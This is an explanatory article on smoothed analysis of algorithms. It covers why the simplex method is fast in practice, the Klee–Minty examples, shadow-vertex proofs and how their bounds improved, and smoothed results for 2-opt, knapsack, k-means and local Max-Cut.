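# Smoothed analysis: guarantees between the average case and the worst case

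## What is smoothed analysis and why was it invented?

Smoothed analysis measures an algorithm's expected cost, usually its running time, on an input that random noise has shifted slightly. An imagined opponent, the adversary, can choose any input before the noise is added. Spielman and Teng (2001) introduced the method in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* to explain why the simplex method, a standard algorithm for planning problems in industry, is fast in everyday use even though its running time on certain inputs grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

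Two older measures were already in use. Write T(x) for the cost of running an algorithm on input x. For inputs of a given size n:

- worst-case cost = the maximum of T(x) over all inputs x
- average-case cost = the expected value of T(r), where r comes from one fixed probability distribution

A worst-case guarantee holds for every allowed input, so whoever relies on it need not know where the inputs come from. But a single bad input can make the guarantee weak, even if the algorithm handles all the others well. An average-case guarantee bounds the algorithm's average performance over a distribution of inputs. Bad inputs hardly affect this average if they are rare enough, but the guarantee applies only to that distribution, which somebody has to choose. The history of the simplex method illustrates both difficulties.

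### Linear programming and the simplex method

Solving a linear program means choosing values for several variables to make a weighted sum of them as large (or as small) as possible, subject to constraints that are linear inequalities. For example, a bakery might want the most profitable mix of loaves and cakes it can make from a limited supply of flour and oven time. The points that satisfy all the constraints form the feasible region, whose corners are called vertices. With two variables, each constraint cuts the plane along a straight line, and the feasible region is a polygon. With three variables it is a solid with flat faces, and with d variables it is the d-dimensional equivalent.

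If a linear program has a solution, then some vertex is a solution (Wright, 2025, *Optimization in Theory and Practice*), so it is enough to search the vertices. But the number of vertices can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, avoids checking every vertex. It starts at one vertex and repeatedly moves along an edge to a neighbouring vertex with a better value of the objective (the weighted sum). Each move is called a pivot step. When no neighbour is better, the current vertex is optimal, because the region has no dents where the search could get stuck. Usually several neighbours are better, and a pivot rule chooses among them. Dantzig's original rule increases the variable that improves the objective most per unit of increase.

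The simplex method works very well in practice. Wright reports that, from the start, users saw it take at most a modest multiple of n pivot steps, where n is the number of variables. Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, describe decades of experience in which the number of steps grows roughly linearly with the dimensions of the problem. Early researchers hoped to prove something similar for every linear program, but Kalai (2010), in *The Work of Daniel A. Spielman*, recounts that this turned out to be false.

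Victor Klee and George Minty published the counterexample in 1972. A worked example under the title *Klee Minty* has three variables: maximise 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, where no variable may be negative and

- x₁ ≤ 5
- 4x₁ + x₂ ≤ 25
- 8x₁ + 4x₂ + x₃ ≤ 125

The feasible region is a lopsided cube with eight vertices. Under Dantzig's rule the simplex method goes through every one of them:

| Pivot steps so far | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Objective |
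|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 30 |
| 3 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 50 |
| 4 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 65 | 95 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 85 | 105 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 125 | 125 |

At the start, each unit of x₁ adds 4 to the objective and each unit of x₃ adds only 1, so the rule increases x₁. But x₁ can only rise to 5, while x₃ can rise to 125. Increasing x₃ first would reach the optimum in a single step.

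The same construction exists for any number of variables. Adler, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein (2014), in *On Simplex Pivoting Rules and Complexity Theory*, write it as maximising x₁, where x_d lies between 0 and 1 and every other x_i lies between εx_{i+1} and 1 − εx_{i+1}. With ε = 0 this is an ordinary cube with 2^d vertices. With a small positive ε the cube tilts slightly, and if its vertices are listed from the lowest objective value to the highest, each is a neighbour of the one before. (For d = 2 the four values are 0, ε, 1 − ε and 1, in order around the square.) A route can therefore improve at every step and still visit every vertex.

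Hosseini (2026) stresses in *U-Examples* that the program itself is easy, since its optimum is adjacent to the starting vertex, and that only the pivot rule makes the path long. With 50 variables, the path has 2^50 − 1 steps, which would take about 36 years at a million steps per second.

Researchers have found examples that take exponential time for almost every major pivot rule, and whether any rule avoids them is still an open question. In 1979, Leonid Khachiyan proved that a different algorithm, the ellipsoid method, solves every linear program in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. The ellipsoid method therefore had a better worst-case guarantee than the simplex method, but it was much slower on actual problems. Wright attributes this to the ellipsoid method typically taking as long as it does in the worst case.

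Average-case analysis was more encouraging. Around 1980 Karl Heinz Borgwardt proved that a version of the simplex method needs only a polynomial number of pivot steps on average, if the constraints come from a distribution that looks the same in every direction. Stephen Smale and others obtained related results. Spielman and Teng called these significant accomplishments but doubted that they revealed much about typical inputs. Every coefficient in such a distribution is random, whereas most coefficients in a practical linear program are zero and the rest reflect the structure of some pipeline or timetable. Bach, Black and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, arguing that random programs differ so much in structure from the ones people solve that the average-case explanation remains incomplete.

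### The definition

Spielman and Teng kept the adversary but took away their precision. Their measure is:

smoothed cost(n, s) = max over x of E[ T(x + s‖x‖g) ]

Here x ranges over all inputs of size n, E is the expected value, and g is a list of independent random numbers from the bell curve (the Gaussian distribution) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. ‖x‖ is a measure of how large the numbers in x are. The noise level s, often written σ, sets the standard deviation of the noise relative to ‖x‖. Without the factor ‖x‖, the adversary could multiply every number in the input by a million and so make the noise too small to matter.

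A smoothed guarantee is a bound that holds for every input the adversary may pick, either on average over the noise, as in this formula, or with high probability.

The maximum is outside the expectation, so the adversary chooses x before the noise is drawn. They may know the algorithm and the distribution of the noise, but not its actual value. An adversary who could see the noise in advance would subtract it from the input, which would bring back the worst case.

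When s = 0, there is no noise and the formula gives the worst case. When s is so large that the noise swamps x, the adversary's choice no longer matters and the formula gives the average over pure noise, which is the average case that Borgwardt studied. The useful range lies in between, and how small s must be depends on the number of variables. If the numbers in each constraint form a vector of length at most 1, independent errors of size s in d coefficients add up to a vector of length about s√d. Bach and Huiberts point out that each constraint therefore contains more noise than structure once s exceeds 1/√d, which is 0.01 for 10,000 variables.

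An algorithm has polynomial smoothed complexity if a polynomial in n and 1/s bounds its smoothed running time. Spielman and Teng deliberately allowed very long running times when s is tiny. They considered requiring a polynomial in n and log(1/s) instead, but judged that too close to a worst-case guarantee, because a linear programming algorithm that met this standard could be converted into one that runs in polynomial time in the worst case. They also observed that the simplex method still runs slowly on its known bad examples when the noise is exponentially small. Under their definition, they proved that one version of the simplex method has polynomial smoothed complexity.

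The mathematician Alan Edelman suggested the name "smoothed analysis", which describes how noise changes a plot of running time over the space of inputs. If the plot is pictured as a landscape, adding noise replaces the height at each point with a weighted average of the heights around it. This smooths the landscape, and the smoothed cost is the height of the highest remaining peak. Spielman and Teng give this explanation in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, a survey they wrote a year after the original paper.

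### An example on the unit interval

One example is an algorithm whose input is a single number between 0 and 1. It takes 1 step on every input except those in one stretch of width 10^-9, where it takes 10^9 steps. To avoid edge effects, we join 0 and 1, so noise that pushes an input past 1 brings it back just above 0.

The worst-case running time is 10^9. For an input drawn uniformly from the interval, the average running time is about 2, because the bad stretch contributes 10^-9 × 10^9 = 1 to the average and the rest of the interval contributes almost exactly 1.

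In the smoothed case, noise moves the adversary's input to a uniformly random point in a window of width 0.01 around it (a standard deviation of about 0.003). The adversary's best choice is an input whose window covers the whole bad stretch. The shifted input then lands in that stretch with probability 10^-9 / 0.01 = 10^-7, so the expected cost is about 1 + 10^-7 × 10^9 = 101. For any window width w between 10^-9 and 1, the same calculation gives about 1 + 1/w, which is the average case at w = 1 and the worst case at w = 10^-9.

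The average of 2 hides a neighbourhood where the expected running time is fifty times higher. With one input number, the gap can't get much larger, because a window of width 0.01 makes up a hundredth of the interval and the expected running time inside it is therefore at most a hundred times the overall average. But real inputs contain many numbers. With ten of them, each free to move within a window of width 0.01, the neighbourhood makes up only 10^-20 of the whole space, and every input in it could be extremely slow without visibly affecting the average. A good average-case guarantee therefore does not imply a good smoothed one.

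If the bad stretch is widened from 10^-9 to 0.02 and the noise stays the same, the adversary can pick the middle of the stretch, and every shifted input still falls inside it. The smoothed complexity is then 10^9, the same as the worst case. Stronger noise would not help much. With a window of width 0.1, the shifted input lands in the stretch a fifth of the time, so the smoothed complexity is still about 200 million. Noise helps only when bad inputs are a small fraction of every neighbourhood, and one has to prove this separately for each algorithm.

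The original example also shows the difference between smoothed guarantees in expectation and those with high probability. The expected cost is 101, but the actual cost is 1 with probability 1 − 10^-7 and 10^9 otherwise. By Markov's inequality, a bound in expectation always yields some bound with high probability. For instance, a cost that is never negative and averages 101 exceeds 10,100 at most one time in a hundred. A bound with high probability does not always yield a bound in expectation. If the cost on the bad stretch rises from 10^9 to 10^15, the chance of hitting it is still one in ten million, but the expected cost rises to about 100 million.

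The kind of bound one needs depends on what happens in the bad case. A bound that holds with high probability may be enough for someone who can stop a slow program and try another. If the bad case takes very long and nobody can interrupt it, the bound has to account for how long it takes, so only a bound on the expected running time will do.

### Where the idea came from

Daniel Spielman was a doctoral student at MIT and Shang-Hua Teng was an instructor there when they began working together. They wanted to improve the simplex method by finding a pivot rule with a polynomial worst-case running time. "We failed in that effort," Spielman says in *Why the Simplex Method, at Age 75, is Still the Go-To Algorithm*, published in Communications of the ACM.

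What they noticed along the way was how hard the bad examples are to construct. Even the three-dimensional ones looked bizarre, he recalls in the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *What is smoothed analysis?*, and it occurred to him that they might be bizarre in a sense one could define. Teng's way of putting it was that nobody could build such an example while wearing boxing gloves. If the numbers in a real problem come from measurements, their last digits are partly accidental, and an input that is bad only when all its digits are exactly right is unlikely to turn up. (Whether the noise in the theorem really corresponds to anything in practical linear programs is disputed; Bach and colleagues are among the doubters.)

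Spielman and Teng discuss several earlier models in which an adversary has only partial control over the input. In 1983, Haimovich and Adler independently studied the worst possible set of coefficients when the directions of the inequalities are random. That too is a maximum over averages, but turning a "≤" into a "≥" produces a completely different program, so the average gives no information about the neighbourhood of any one input. Work on "semi-random" inputs was closer to smoothed analysis. In that work, an adversary proposes an input such as a graph bit by bit, and some of the adversary's decisions are reversed at random.

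The paper appeared at the ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing in 2001 and won the Gödel Prize in 2008. Spielman received the Rolf Nevanlinna Prize in 2010, partly for this work. Kalai calls the proof "truly a tour de force" in his account of Spielman's achievements.

One of the first questions people asked was whether adding noise on purpose could make linear programs faster to solve. Spielman said no in the Heidelberg Laureate Forum interview. On the bad inputs, a small change in the data can change the solution a great deal, so the solution to the noisy program might be far from the solution to the original.

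## How does random noise make the simplex method fast?

Spielman and Teng proved their theorem for linear programs with d variables and n constraints. The adversary picks an objective and n constraints of the form a·x ≤ b, where x is the list of variables, a·x is a weighted sum of them and b is a limit. The adversary must scale the program so that the d + 1 numbers in each constraint (the d coefficients and the limit) form a vector of length at most 1. Gaussian noise with standard deviation s then shifts each of those numbers independently but leaves the objective unchanged.

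The proofs bound the number of pivot steps, because each step takes only a polynomial amount of arithmetic. Huiberts, Lee and Zhang explain in *Upper and Lower Bounds on the Smoothed Complexity of the Simplex Method* (2025) that the noise levels of most interest are smaller than a fixed power of 1/d but not exponentially small in d.

Spielman and Teng's proof and its successors all analyse the same pivot rule, the shadow vertex rule.

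### The shadow vertex rule

Saul Gass and Thomas Saaty published this rule in 1955, and Borgwardt later gave it its name. It needs two objectives: the real one, c, and an auxiliary one, c₀, for which the starting vertex is already optimal. The method gradually turns one into the other, using the blend (1 − λ)c₀ + λc:

1. Start with λ = 0 at the vertex that is optimal for c₀.
2. Raise λ until the current vertex is about to lose its optimality. At that moment the blended objective has the same value all along one of the edges that leave the vertex.
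3. Follow that edge to the next vertex, which is optimal for slightly larger λ. This is one pivot step. (If the edge never ends, the objective has no maximum.)
4. Repeat until λ = 1.

Suppose the feasible region is a cube with x₁, x₂ and x₃ between 0 and 1, the real objective is 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, and the auxiliary one is −x₁ − x₂ − x₃. The method starts at the vertex (0, 0, 0). The blended objective has weights 4λ − 1, 3λ − 1 and 2λ − 1. The first weight becomes positive at λ = 1/4, so the method raises x₁ to 1. It raises x₂ at λ = 1/3 and x₃ at λ = 1/2, and reaches the optimum (1, 1, 1) after three pivot steps.

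The two objectives span a plane. Projecting the feasible region onto this plane gives a polygon called the region's shadow. Every blended objective lies in the plane, so its value at a point depends only on where the point projects. A vertex that is optimal for some blend therefore projects to the boundary of the polygon, and as λ rises the method moves along that boundary from corner to corner. The cube's shadow is a hexagon. Six of the eight vertices project to its corners, the other two project inside it, and the method follows three of its six sides.

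The number of pivot steps is therefore at most the number of corners, which is called the shadow size. Without noise, the shadow size can be as large as 2^d.

Spielman and Teng chose the shadow vertex rule because it makes the route easy to describe. A vertex is on the route exactly when it is optimal for some blend of c₀ and c, and one can check this without following the route, whereas under most other rules, whether the method reaches a vertex depends on all its earlier moves. The expected length of the route is then the sum of each possible vertex's probability of being on it.

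### Why noise limits the number of corners

The effect is easiest to see in the plane. A rubber band stretched round a million points spaced evenly on a circle of radius 1 forms a polygon with a corner at every point. Each corner sticks out beyond the line through its two neighbours by only about 2 × 10^-11. If noise with s = 0.0001 shifts all the points, most of them end up inside the rubber band.

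A corner has to stick out by about s to survive reliably. A point on the circle sticks out by about δ²/2 beyond the line through two other points at an angle δ on either side of it. The surviving corners should therefore be about √(2s) apart, which leaves room for roughly 2π/√(2s), or 440. Huiberts and colleagues proved a similar bound for any n starting points within the circle. The expected number of corners is at most a constant times (√(log n) + (log n)^(1/4)/√s), which nearly matches a known lower bound.

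In a linear program, the noise is applied to the constraints rather than directly to the corners of the shadow, but a standard duality argument connects the two. If every limit b equals 1, the coefficients of each constraint can be treated as a point in d-dimensional space. The plane spanned by the two objectives slices the convex hull of these n points (the d-dimensional version of the rubber band) in a polygon, and the shadow has at most one more corner than this polygon has edges. So it is enough to count the edges of a slice through the convex hull of noisy points.

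Spielman and Teng's intuition was that the simplex method should make reasonable progress each time it rounds a corner that is not flat. A corner, or vertex, is a point where d constraints meet, and it is nearly flat if their coefficient vectors are nearly dependent. Noise makes this unlikely for any particular set of d constraints. That does not prove the method is fast, because the sets that form vertices are not a random sample of all sets, and the method might happen to visit flat vertices. But each vertex on a shadow route is optimal for a known kind of objective, so Spielman and Teng could bound the probability that the visited vertices are flat.

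*A Friendly Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Dadush and Huiberts, 2020) gives a simpler argument, which bounds the number of edges of the slice by dividing its perimeter by the length of its edges. When s is small, the slice fits inside a disc of radius not much larger than 1, so its perimeter is not much more than 2π. If every edge has an expected length of at least ℓ, given that it appears, then the expected number of edges is at most about 2π/ℓ.

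The hard part is to show that the edges are not too short. Each edge arises where the plane cuts through a flat face of the hull, and the corners of that face are d noisy points. Two effects limit the length of the cut:

- Noise makes the face at least about s/√d wide, on average, in the direction of the cut.
- The plane may cut the face near its rim, where the cut is shorter. On average this costs at most a further factor of about s/(d^(3/2)√(log n)).

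Multiplying the two gives an edge length of about s²/(d²√(log n)), so the shadow size is at most of order s^-2 d²√(log n). (Faces that are extremely unlikely to appear need no such guarantee. There are at most "n choose d" possible faces, and those with a probability below 2 divided by that number add at most 2 edges to the expected total.)

This proof needs noise whose probability density changes gradually and which rarely produces very large shifts, but the noise doesn't have to follow a bell curve. Dadush and Huiberts also prove a bound for Laplace noise, which has heavier tails. Their method doesn't cover noise drawn uniformly from a bounded interval, because the density drops abruptly to zero at the ends.

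Huiberts and colleagues noticed that dividing by the shortest possible edge is too pessimistic, because an edge that is long before the noise is added will probably still be long afterwards. They therefore count long and short edges separately.

To see how much this helps, take a polygon inside a disc of radius 1, and suppose that the far end of each edge is at least 0.0001 away from the line through the previous edge. Every edge is then at least 0.0001 long, and dividing the perimeter by this length allows up to about 63,000 edges. But we can also split the edges at a length of 0.01:

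- At most 2π/0.01, or 628, edges are longer than this.
- At the start of each shorter edge, the boundary has to turn by at least 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01 radians to get far enough from the previous line. The turns of a polygon add up to 2π, so there are at most 628 shorter edges as well.

The total is below 1,260. In general, if the minimum distance is γ, the number of edges is at most on the order of 1/√γ instead of 1/γ. Huiberts and colleagues used a probabilistic version of this argument to reduce the dependence on the noise from s^(-2) to s^(-3/2).

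### From a shadow to a complete algorithm

The bound on the shadow size assumes that the method already has a starting vertex and that the plane was chosen independently of the noise, so it does not yet give a bound for a complete algorithm. A real algorithm is given only the noisy program. If it searches that program for a starting vertex and then chooses an auxiliary objective to suit that vertex, the plane depends on the noise and the bound no longer applies.

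Spielman and Teng dealt with this by treating the noise as two shifts, the second much smaller than the first. They showed that the second shift is unlikely to change the algorithm's choice of plane by much, so they could treat the plane as fixed after the first shift and apply their shadow bound to the second. The drawback is that the bound then relies on much weaker noise. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the noise level falls from s to s^5/(d^8.5 n^14).

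This is why the exponents in their theorem are so large. Their shadow bound is of order s^-6 d^3 n. Substituting the weaker noise level turns s^-6 into s^-30 and adds 51 to the exponent of d and 84 to that of n. The starting phase contributes another factor of nd, for a total of s^-30 d^55 n^86 pivot steps.

In 2009 Roman Vershynin found a starting phase that avoids most of this loss. Bach and Huiberts use an adapted version with three phases:

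1. Replace every limit b by 1. The point where all variables are 0 then satisfies every constraint. Add d artificial constraints that meet at a known vertex, placed at random and independently of the noise, and walk from there to the optimum for some objective. With constant probability the artificial constraints do not get in the way of the true optimum. If they do, draw new ones and try again.
2. Add a variable t and change each constraint to a·x + (1 − b)t ≤ 1. At t = 0 this is the program from the first phase, and at t = 1 it is the original one. Use the shadow vertex rule to increase t until it reaches 1. If it cannot get that far, the original constraints contradict one another.
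3. The method is now at a vertex of the original program. Walk from there to the optimum for the real objective.

None of these walks uses a plane that depends on the noise in the constraints, so the shadow bound applies with little loss. According to Huiberts and colleagues, a complete algorithm of Vershynin's type needs at most about twice as many pivot steps as the largest expected shadow size for n + d constraints, if s is small. Borgwardt's starting phase, which brings in the variables one at a time, is even simpler but adds a factor of about d.

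### How the bounds improved

The table gives the main term of each bound for small s, without constant factors. Amit Deshpande and Daniel Spielman improved the shadow bound in 2005. The total in their row comes from combining that improved bound with Spielman and Teng's starting phase. The last column shows how much halving the noise level increases the bound on total pivot steps.

| Result | Shadow size | Total pivot steps | Effect of halving s |
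|---|---|---|---|
| Spielman and Teng | s^-6 d^3 n | s^-30 d^55 n^86 | × 1.07 billion |
| Deshpande and Spielman | s^-2 d n^2 log n | s^-10 d^19 n^31 | × 1,024 |
| Vershynin | s^-4 d^3 | s^-4 d^3 (log n)^2 log log n | × 16 |
| Dadush and Huiberts | s^-2 d^2 (log n)^1/2 | the same | × 4 |
| Huiberts and colleagues | s^-3/2 d^13/4 (log n)^5/4 | the same | × 2.83 |
| Bach and Huiberts | s^-1/2 d^11/4 (log n)^7/4 | the same | × 1.41 |

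The exponent of s measures how sensitive the bad inputs are to noise. Halving the noise could let an adversary make the method a billion times slower under the first bound, but at most about 41% slower under the latest one. Vershynin also replaced the powers of n with logarithms, so adding constraints hardly affects the bound.

The bound in each row is not always lower than the one above it. Ignoring logarithms, the bound of Huiberts and colleagues is lower than Dadush and Huiberts's only if s is below about d^(-5/2), which is 0.00001 for 100 variables.

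For a program with 100 variables, 1,000 constraints and s = 0.0001, the first bound is about 10^488 pivot steps. But there are only about 10^140 ways to choose 100 constraints out of 1,000, and the region can't have more vertices than that, so the original theorem gives no information for a program of this size. It mattered because it was the first polynomial bound. The latest formula gives about 900 million steps, ignoring constant factors. In practice the number of steps tends to grow in proportion to d + n, which is 1,100 here, so even the best bound is far too high.

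### A plane with a random direction

Bach and Huiberts obtained their bound by changing the algorithm as well as the proof. In the earlier analyses, the two objectives that span the plane are fixed in advance. An adversary who knows them can arrange the constraints so that the plane is almost aligned with some part of the feasible region, which crowds the corners of the shadow together. Only the small noise in the constraints counteracts this crowding.

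In the new method, the algorithm draws a random direction Z and uses it as the auxiliary objective. Z and the real objective c span the plane. The adversary cannot predict Z, and its randomness does not weaken as s gets smaller.

The proof shows that most vertices along the route are well separated. It combines two facts:

- A vertex is optimal for an objective if one can write that objective as a sum of the coefficient vectors of the d constraints that meet there, with no negative weights. If one of the weights is close to 0, the vertex is only barely optimal. For 99% of the vertices on the route, there is a blend of Z and c for which every weight is at least about 0.005/d. This follows from the randomness of Z alone, by a theorem of Bach and colleagues.
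- At 80% or more of the vertices on the route, all the other constraints have room to spare. The slack is at least s/(5000 d^(3/2)(ln n)^(3/2)) times the vertex's distance from the origin. This part uses the noise in the constraints.

A pivot step releases one constraint and gains some slack on it. The blended objective then drops by that slack times the constraint's weight. Relative to the distance from the origin, this drop is at least 10^-6 × s/(d^(5/2)(ln n)^(3/2)), which is proportional to s. Counting long edges and sharp turns separately, as Huiberts and colleagues did, then gives a number of corners proportional to 1/√s. Their own bound of s^-3/2 corresponds to a minimum drop of order s³.

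Near the end of the walk, the random part fades as the blend approaches c, which the adversary chose. To handle this, Bach and Huiberts divide the route at the objectives Z + c, Z + 2c, Z + 4c and so on. Each doubling cuts both the guaranteed turn at each corner and the angle left to cover in that stretch by about half, so the two effects cancel out. After a number of doublings proportional to d log n, the blend is so close to c that the method needs at most 7 more steps on average. These stretches add a factor of √(d log n) to the final bound, but Bach and Huiberts expect a more careful analysis to remove most of it.

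The random direction may shorten the simplex path as well as simplify the proof. In numerical experiments by Huiberts and colleagues, the shadow of one specially built program on a fixed plane seemed to grow like s^-3/4 as the noise decreased. If that is right, a bound of s^-1/2 cannot hold for fixed planes.

### How much lower the bounds could go

Every simplex method moves along the edges of the feasible region, so it needs at least as many steps as there are edges on the shortest path from its starting vertex to the optimum. The diameter of a region is the number of edges on the shortest path between the two vertices that are furthest apart.

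In 1957 Warren Hirsch asked whether the diameter is always at most n − d. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but its diameter was only about 5% larger than n − d, as Huiberts recounts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. Kalai and Daniel Kleitman had already proved that a path of at most n^(log₂ d + 2) steps always exists. It remained open whether some polynomial in n and d is always enough. In November 2026 OpenAI showed that no polynomial is enough, a result that Kalai discusses in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming* (2026). So no pivot rule can guarantee a polynomial number of steps on every linear program, and a polynomial guarantee for the simplex method needs some further assumption about the input, such as noise.

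Huiberts and colleagues proved the first substantial lower bound with noise, which limits how far the upper bound can still fall. They built programs with only 4d − 13 constraints for which the shadow has at least about 1/√(s d √(log d)) corners after the noise, or 2^d if that is smaller. This result applies only to the shadow vertex rule, and only when the adversary also chooses the auxiliary objective.

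Bach and Huiberts's lower bound holds for every pivot rule because it bounds the diameter. They choose constraints that make the feasible region nearly a ball. Each constraint touches the ball at one point, and these points are so dense that every direction is within s of one of them. The noise roughens the surface, but the region stays nearly round.

In the dual picture, each vertex of the region corresponds to a flat face of a hull that is also nearly round. A flat face that fits between two spheres whose radii differ by η has width at most of order √η, for the same reason that only 440 of the million points on the circle remained corners. Here η is roughly proportional to s. To get from the vertex that maximises an objective to the one that minimises it, a simplex method has to follow a chain of at least about 1/√s faces from one side of the hull to the other. With high probability, the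 number of steps is at least √(d − 1) / (24√(s√(ln(4/s)))).

This matches the exponent of s in the upper bound, but the construction needs about (4/s)^d constraints. With 10 variables and s = 0.00001, that is about 10^56 constraints, and the theorem guarantees that the longest of the shortest paths has at least 21 steps. The formula for the upper bound gives about 900 million steps for the same program. Bach and Huiberts warn against reading the lower bound as a sign of real-world performance.

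No bound that is polynomial in d, 1/s and log n can have a smaller exponent of 1/s than 1/2, apart from logarithmic factors. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way To Optimize* (2025) reported that the leading approach to the simplex method "can't get any better", which is true only in this narrower sense. The theorem doesn't rule out a bound with a lower power of 1/s and a small power of n^(1/d). In the construction, n^(1/d) is about 4/s, which is enormous, but for a program with 100 variables and 1,000 constraints it is only 1.07. A bound of that form could therefore still be a real improvement for programs of ordinary size.

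The dependence on d is also unsettled, since the upper bound contains d^(11/4) and the lower bound only d^(1/2). For very strong noise, the upper bound should approach Borgwardt's average-case result, of order d^(3/2) √(log n), but the proof only gives d^3 (log n)^2. Bach and Huiberts nevertheless think that, now that the exponent of s is settled, it would be more useful to develop models closer to real linear programs and solvers than to close these gaps, and Bach and colleagues have begun to do so.

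## Which other algorithms does smoothed analysis explain, and where does noise not help?

The proofs for the simplex method require a lot of geometry. The proofs for many other algorithms are shorter, partly because they describe the noise in a more convenient way.

In the density-bound model, the adversary chooses a probability density for each input number instead of the number itself. Each number is then drawn independently from its density on [0, 1], and no density may exceed a fixed bound φ. When φ = 1, the adversary must choose the uniform density, so the model gives an average case. When φ = 100, the adversary can confine each number to any interval of width 0.01, and as φ grows the model approaches the worst case. Gaussian noise with standard deviation s has a density of at most 1/(s√(2π)), or about 0.4/s, so s = 0.01 corresponds to a φ of about 40.

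Most proofs in this model rely on the fact that a random number with density at most φ falls in any given interval of width ε with probability at most φε.

### A complete proof for 2-opt

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through n cities. The 2-opt heuristic starts with any tour and repeatedly shortens it by removing two edges and reconnecting the two pieces the other way round, until no such exchange helps. In experiments, the number of exchanges grows more slowly than n², but in 1975 George Lueker constructed examples on which 2-opt can take exponentially many.

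Englert, Röglin and Vöcking (2016), in *Smoothed Analysis of the 2-Opt Algorithm for the General TSP*, let the adversary choose a density for the length of each edge. If every pair of cities has an edge, there are fewer than n²/2 edges, and their simplest proof runs as follows:

1. An exchange that replaces edges of length ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ with edges of length ℓ₃ and ℓ₄ shortens the tour by ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ − ℓ₃ − ℓ₄. Fix the last three lengths. The gain is then between 0 and ε only if ℓ₁ lies in one particular interval of width ε, which has probability at most φε.
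2. There are fewer than n⁴/8 ways to choose the two edges to remove and at most two ways to reconnect the pieces, so there are fewer than n⁴/4 possible exchanges. The probability that any of them gains between 0 and ε is at most n⁴φε/4.
3. No edge is longer than 1, so the first tour has length at most n. If 2-opt takes t steps or more, at least one of them gains no more than n/t. Putting ε = n/t into the previous bound shows that this has probability at most n⁵φ/(4t).
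4. The tour gets shorter at every step, so no tour appears twice and there are at most n! steps. The expected number of steps is the sum, over all t from 1 to n!, of the probability of taking at least t steps. This is at most n⁵φ/4 times 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n!. For more than three cities that sum is at most n ln n, so the expected number of steps is at most (n⁶φ ln n)/4.

The bound holds for every starting tour and for every way of choosing among the available exchanges. It depends on the cap of n! steps, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit. But the sum grows so slowly that, with this cap, it contributes only a factor of n ln n to the bound.

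For 1,000 cities and φ = 100, the bound is about 1.7 × 10^20 steps, but the experiments suggest fewer than a million. Much of the excess comes from assuming that every step gains as little as the worst one. To avoid this, Englert and colleagues group the steps into pairs in which one exchange adds an edge and a later one removes it. The probability that both gains in a pair are below ε is of order φ²ε², and there are only about n⁶ possible pairs. The smallest gain from a pair is therefore typically around 1/(n³φ), compared with 1/(n⁴φ) for a single exchange, and the bound falls to order n⁴φ.

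Analyzing longer chains of linked exchanges gives a bound of order m·n·φ·16^√(ln m) for a graph with m edges. This is the paper's main theorem, but it improves on the bound from pairs only when 16^√(ln m) is smaller than √m. Ignoring constant factors, that requires about 2 × 10^13 edges, or more than six million cities.

If the cities are points in the plane, moving a point by adding noise changes the lengths of all its edges. Englert, Röglin and Vöcking (2023), in *Worst Case and Probabilistic Analysis of the 2-Opt Algorithm for the TSP*, constructed sets of 16k points on which 2-opt can take 2^(k+4) − 22 steps, or about 1.8 × 10^16 steps for 800 points. If each point is instead drawn from a density of at most φ over the unit square, the expected number of steps for n points is at most of order n^(4+1/3) φ^(8/3) log(nφ). For Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, φ is about 0.16/s², so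 this bound grows like s^(-16/3) as s shrinks. Manthey and van Rhijn (2022), in *Improved Smoothed Analysis of 2-Opt for the Euclidean TSP*, analysed Gaussian noise directly and improved all existing bounds for it.

Smoothed analysis explains the quality of the tours less well. On average, the worst tour at which 2-opt can stop is longer than the best one by a factor of at most a constant times √φ. With s = 0.01, √φ is about 40, whereas in practice 2-opt finds tours within a few percent of the optimum.

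### Knapsack, clustering and graph cuts

The same approach works for several other popular algorithms. Constant factors are left out of the last column.

| Algorithm | What the noise changes | Worst case | Bound with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemhauser–Ullmann algorithm for packing n items | profits | 2^n selections to list | n²φ |
| k-means, for n points in d dimensions | coordinates of the points | exponential in n, even in the plane | n^34 k^34 d^8 (log n)^4 / s^6 |
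| Flip, when all n vertices are joined | edge weights | exponential | n^7.83 φ |
| Flip, on any graph | edge weights | exponential | φ n^(c√log n), for a constant c |

The knapsack problem is to choose items with the highest total profit within a weight limit. The Nemhauser–Ullmann algorithm processes the items one at a time and keeps a list of Pareto-optimal selections. A selection is Pareto-optimal if no other selection is at least as light and at least as profitable, and better in one of these respects. If item i's weight and profit are both proportional to 2^i, a heavier selection is always more profitable, so the list for n items contains all 2^n selections.

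René Beier and Berthold Vöcking proved the first polynomial bound on the expected length of the list in 2003, and later reduced it to order n²φ with Heiko Röglin. The bound holds even though the adversary has full control of the weights. Total profit lies between 0 and n. Cutting this range into slices of width ε gives n/ε slices, each of which contains the profit of a Pareto-optimal selection with probability at most about nφε. Multiplying the number of slices by this probability gives n²φ. For 50 items and φ = 100, that is 250,000 selections, compared with about 10^15 in the worst case.

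The k-means method divides n points into k clusters. It assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Manthey and Röglin's *Smoothed Analysis* uses it as one of two main examples, alongside the Nemhauser–Ullmann algorithm. The earliest smoothed bound was polynomial in n^k and 1/s, which is too large to be useful when there are many clusters. The bound in the table is polynomial in all the parameters, but its exponent of 34 makes it a poor guide to actual running times.

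In local Max-Cut, the task is to divide the vertices of a graph into two groups so that moving any single vertex to the other group would not increase the total weight of the edges between the groups. The Flip heuristic moves one vertex at a time until no move increases this weight. *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search* (2022) counts Flip among the successes of smoothed analysis, along with the family of heuristics that includes 2-opt.

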